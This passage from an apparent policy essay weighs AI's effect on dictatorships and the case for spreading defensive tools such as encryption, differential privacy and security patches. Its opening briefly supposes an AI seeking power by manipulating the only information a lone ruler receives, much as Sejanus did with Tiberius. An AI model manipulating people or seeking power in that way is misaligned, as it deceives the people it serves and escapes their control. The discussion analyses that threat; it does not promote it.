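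Harari's other argument is stronger. An AI that wanted power, or people who wanted it through AI, would have to win over a legislature, courts, parties and newspapers in a democracy, but in a dictatorship they would need to manipulate only one suspicious man. Harari compares this to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri while Sejanus, the commander of his guard, decided what news reached him. A ruler who learns about plots only from an algorithm can't easily tell whether the defence minister is disloyal or the algorithm is wrong.

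Rulers have faced this problem with human advisers, and Tiberius solved it by having Sejanus executed. A modern ruler could run several AI systems and compare their warnings, much as dictators have set rival security services against each other. But the systems may make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data or distilled them from the same model. The danger Harari describes could therefore make an autocrat less secure, and perhaps less willing to automate. It would not make his subjects freer, because whoever took control of his AI would also control his police.

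### Spreading the defences first

If every general-purpose release helps rulers as well as their opponents, governments and companies could try to spread protective tools faster than other tools. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues for speeding up technology that helps people defend themselves and doesn't concentrate power. In *I support it only if it's open source* (2025), he suggests supporting some technologies that shift power from one group to another only if everyone can have them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), writing about safety policy in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reach a similar conclusion. They point out that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as more developers appear and blocks good uses along with bad ones, and they urge governments to reduce the harm AI would do at each level of spread.

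Whether a tool is defensive depends on who uses it and where. Software that detects faked videos helps an editor check a story, but a censor could use it to dismiss real footage. Encryption is about as close to purely defensive as a tool gets, because nobody can use it to jail a critic. Security fixes come close too.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to work on tools that protect privacy, explain automated decisions and help people evade surveillance. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise to data so that analysts can see patterns but learn little about any one person. It would make mass data collection less useful, but an interior ministry that owns the data won't add the noise. They concede that it also can't stop a government from ordering people to install cameras. Explanations have a similar weakness, since they help only if a court will listen. In 2020 a Dutch court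 stopped SyRI, a secret system for flagging possible welfare fraud, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it worked, but no court in Xinjiang would have done that.

That leaves defences that don't need the ruler's cooperation. If a company uses the best AI to find and fix flaws in a phone's software before others get the same AI, a journalist in Minsk is better protected against spyware without asking for help or appearing on any list of aid recipients. This applies Toner's buffer to dissidents, though she wrote about terrorists. But attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was, and the best models can already turn many known flaws into working attacks. People whose phones no longer get updates would be in more danger than before.

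Giving stronger models to selected dissident groups would be harder. Anthropic can vet a bank, but an underground newspaper can't safely prove who runs it, and a list of approved groups would help the police find dissidents if it leaked. The June 2026 order also made no exception for foreigners who oppose their governments.

A ruler can ban a protective tool or treat its users as suspects, as Mali's system does with people who use a VPN. That is harder, though not impossible, when the tool is part of a product that millions of people, including his own officials, use every day. In late 2022, people in China used AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby iPhones, to share slogans against Xi Jinping. That November, Apple limited the feature on phones sold in China so that owners could receive files from strangers for only ten minutes at a time.
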